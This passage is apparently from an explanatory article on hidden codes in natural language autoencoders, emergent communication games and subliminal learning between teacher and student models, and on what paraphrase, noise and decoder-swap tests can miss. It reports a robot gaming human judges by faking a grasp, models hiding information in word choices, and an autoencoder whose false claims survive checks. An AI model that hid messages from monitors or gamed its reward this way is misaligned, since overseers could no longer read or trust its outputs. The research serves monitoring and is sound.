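The four steps describe an incentive, and training doesn't always follow it. In one naming game, adding shape to a code for colour would have raised the reward, but the networks never learned to do so. When Capone's speaker trained on all the rules at once, it sent nearly the same message every time.

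The result also depends on which solution training finds first. An image translator could show every nucleus and recover the mask from the visible shapes. But once a hidden copy of the mask allows near-perfect recovery, making the nuclei visible would barely reduce $R$. A warm start may help an NLA for the same reason, since plain descriptions already reduce $R$ when joint training begins. But an NLA with an FVE of 0.7 leaves 30 per cent of the variance unexplained, so additional information, readable or not, could reduce $R$ further.

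Raising $\lambda$ increases the penalty for hiding only if $A$ responds to the hiding. A reward based entirely on appearance can also fail. *AI Finds A Way* describes a robot that was trained on people's judgements of video clips and learned to hold its claw between the camera and an object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object.

### Training through the decoder or on its score

CycleGAN's encoder learns from gradients calculated through its decoder for every colour value in a map. It can therefore learn a code spread over thousands of pixels, each contributing very little.

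An NLA's verbalizer gets much less guidance. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't pass the reconstructor's error back into it. In their versions for open models, the verbalizer writes a group of explanations for each activation, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. In simplified form, the change to its weights $\phi$ is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r - \bar{r})\,\nabla_\phi \log p_\phi(z \mid h)\big]$$

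Here $r$ is the reward for explanation $z$ of activation $h$, $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward, and $p_\phi(z \mid h)$ is the probability of writing that explanation. Every token in the explanation gets the same reward, so the reward doesn't directly identify which words helped.

That signal can be weak. Suppose an odd choice of word adds 0.001 to the reward, while rewards for different explanations typically vary by 0.05. Detecting the difference with reasonable confidence would take about 20,000 explanations with the word and 20,000 without it. Training can still accumulate many small updates, so training on reward alone makes such a code slower to find but does not rule it out.

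The naming games also used only reward, and their symbols did not reliably acquire human meanings. But each message was a single symbol from a list of 10 or 100, so the reward applied directly to that choice and trial and error had far fewer possibilities to explore. The French translator also learned from reward and wrote whole sentences, yet it still changed the meaning of "punk", so message length can't be the whole explanation. Some early NLA runs, which also trained the verbalizer only with reward, produced garbled text while the FVE rose.

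Wang and Lee's summarizer comes closer to a direct comparison. Its generator hid information in word probabilities when these went straight to the reconstructor. Drawing actual words instead prevented this. But drawing words both blocks gradients and removes the fine numerical differences that carried the information, so the result doesn't show which change mattered.

### Starting point, penalties, fixed decoders and training time

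Comparing results within a single study is more informative than comparing an NLA with a naming game, but most within-study comparisons still involved changes to more than one factor.

| Change | Result | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Warm start for an NLA | Readable text, where some earlier runs had become garbled | The researchers report no matched runs |
| English training before a picture game | People picked the right picture 62% of the time, up from 50% | The speaker also learned how to describe pictures |
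| Penalty for leaving the original English | People's success rose from 62% to 69% | The speaker also learned less from the reward, and its own listener's success fell from 82% to 79% |
| Fixed listener in place of a learning one | People's success rose from 69% to 75% in one system and fell from 71% to 68% in another | The fixed listener had trained on human captions |
| Concept network frozen before the classifier trained | Less extra information in x-ray scores | Freezing also removed the reward for helping the classifier |

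Starting from human language helps, but a network can still drift away from it during training. The French translator began with good English, but its English score then fell by more than half. Training can also preserve a bad start. Zhang and Turner's NLA began by making false claims and kept making them as its reconstructions improved.

Penalizing a model for moving away from its starting point slows changes in its wording, but offers little protection against a code that uses ordinary, probable sentences, such as one where the choice among several true facts carries the message. A fixed decoder can't adapt to a new convention, but its existing sensitivities can still be exploited, as in Chu and colleagues' search for altered maps. The decoder in that search was a generator that had already trained with its partner, so its sensitivity may have come from joint training.

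The amount of training is hard to compare across systems because the data and computation in one step can vary widely. Lu and colleagues offer better evidence from a single system, whose English deteriorated sharply once ordinary reward training resumed. The paraphrase tests on Claude's NLAs apply only to the amount of training those NLAs received.

NLAs have a warm start from human language and a penalty for leaving it, while the basic naming games have neither. The two also differ in model size, message length and task, so the NLAs' readable English can't be attributed to any one of these differences. Retraining the same NLA with the warm start, the penalty and the reconstructor's updates removed one at a time would separate their effects.

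### Subliminal learning

In a study published in 2025 and in *Nature* in 2026, Cloud, Le and colleagues found that a model's outputs can carry hidden information even when no part of the loss rewards it. A "teacher" model with a preference for some animal wrote number sequences. The researchers filtered out explicit references to the animal and trained a "student" model to imitate the remaining sequences. The student then named the teacher's preferred animal more often when asked for its favourite. The teacher received no reward for influencing the student, and the student's loss measured only how well it predicted the numbers. This resembles the digit example, where a frozen concept network leaked information that its training had not rewarded it for passing on.

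The original explanation depended on a shared starting model. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, gives a version of the mathematics. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small amount $\Delta$, and $J$ describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. Matching the teacher's outputs under squared error moves the student in the direction $\mathbb{E}[J^\top J]\Delta$. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's own change is

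$$\Delta^\top \mathbb{E}[J^\top J]\,\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[\|J\Delta\|^2\big] \ge 0$$

To a first approximation, the student's first step goes partly towards the teacher or at right angles to that direction, whatever data it trains on. The calculation guarantees this only if the two models start from the same weights.

Later experiments show that transmission is much stronger when the teacher and student start from the same point, but can happen even when they don't. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many pairs of small Pythia language models and counted how many students gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did.

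| What teacher and student had in common | Students above every control | Median rise in probability among those students |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same order of training data | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |

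Even the smallest of these shares was well above chance. Transmission also occurred between Pythia and OLMo models, which have different architectures. The strongest results between different Pythia models often followed long training that made the students worse at ordinary text, so training in practice might transmit less.

Madl also found transmission without shared initial weights. After Madl removed a company's name from the loss, the student's probability for that name still rose to 0.40 on average, because tokens with similar output weights carried the preference.

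Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect is fragile. LoRA is a training method that freezes a model's original weights and trains a small set of added ones. In their experiments, mainly on Qwen and Gemma models, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did find it when they trained all the weights of a small Pythia model, so LoRA isn't always necessary. However, the two studies used different models and training settings.

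### What each kind of test can miss

A negative result is one that shows no sign of a hidden code, and its meaning depends on the type of test.

**Disturbing the surface** includes adding noise, compressing an image and randomly swapping synonyms. If the hidden information can still be recovered, the code may be robust to that disturbance or sit in features it doesn't change, or the disturbance may be too light. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, a 2026 paper, compared the probabilities a model assigned to the same text after biased and neutral prompts. Five tokens per sequence accounted for about 70 per cent of the difference. If a code sat in five words and each had a one-in-ten chance of being replaced, all five would remain unchanged 59 per cent of the time.

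The result can also vary between models. Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's numbers with random ones that had the same frequencies, which removed any information in their order. The Pythia students kept 40 to 92 per cent of the effect, but the OLMo students kept only 5 to 36 per cent. Testing only OLMo would have made number frequencies seem to matter little.

**Keeping the meaning and changing the form** includes paraphrasing, translating and reordering. If the hidden information can still be recovered after these changes, a code in the wording probably doesn't account for most of the recovery. The choice of facts could still carry a code, and so could false claims that the paraphrase preserves, such as the market and the mirror in Dingeto's stories. If the recovery score falls slightly, the wording could also carry a small code.

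The naming games use random pictures to remove meaning from the input. If the receiver still succeeds, the networks can communicate without recognisable objects. Even if it fails, the symbols may lack human meanings. For example, Dessì and colleagues' altered photographs reduced success on noise to chance, but the symbols still matched object categories only partly. Networks may also fail because the input is unlike anything in their training.

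**Changing the message and watching the receiver** tests whether part of the message has an effect. If no effect appears, another part of the message may repeat the same information, or the effect may be too small for the measure to detect. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, changing one token moved the reconstructed activation by 1.6 degrees, but the reconstruction was already 22 degrees from the true activation.

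Context can also hide an effect. Nief and colleagues trained one Qwen student on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. The student mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers when the prompt began with the same instructions as in training, but in only 12.9 per cent without them. The original model's rate was 8.9 per cent, so a test without the instructions would have missed most of the change.

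Passing this kind of test doesn't show that a claim is true either. Dingeto therefore classifies each claim by whether it is true and by whether changing it affects the reconstruction. A false claim that strongly affects the reconstruction passes the test but misleads the reader.

Replacing the decoder with one that never trained with the encoder can expose a private code that survives paraphrasing. The new decoder may still succeed on a code that people can't read, particularly if both decoders began as copies of the same model and share its unusual sensitivities. A decoder from an unrelated model is less likely to do this, but it may fail on plain text because the style is unfamiliar.
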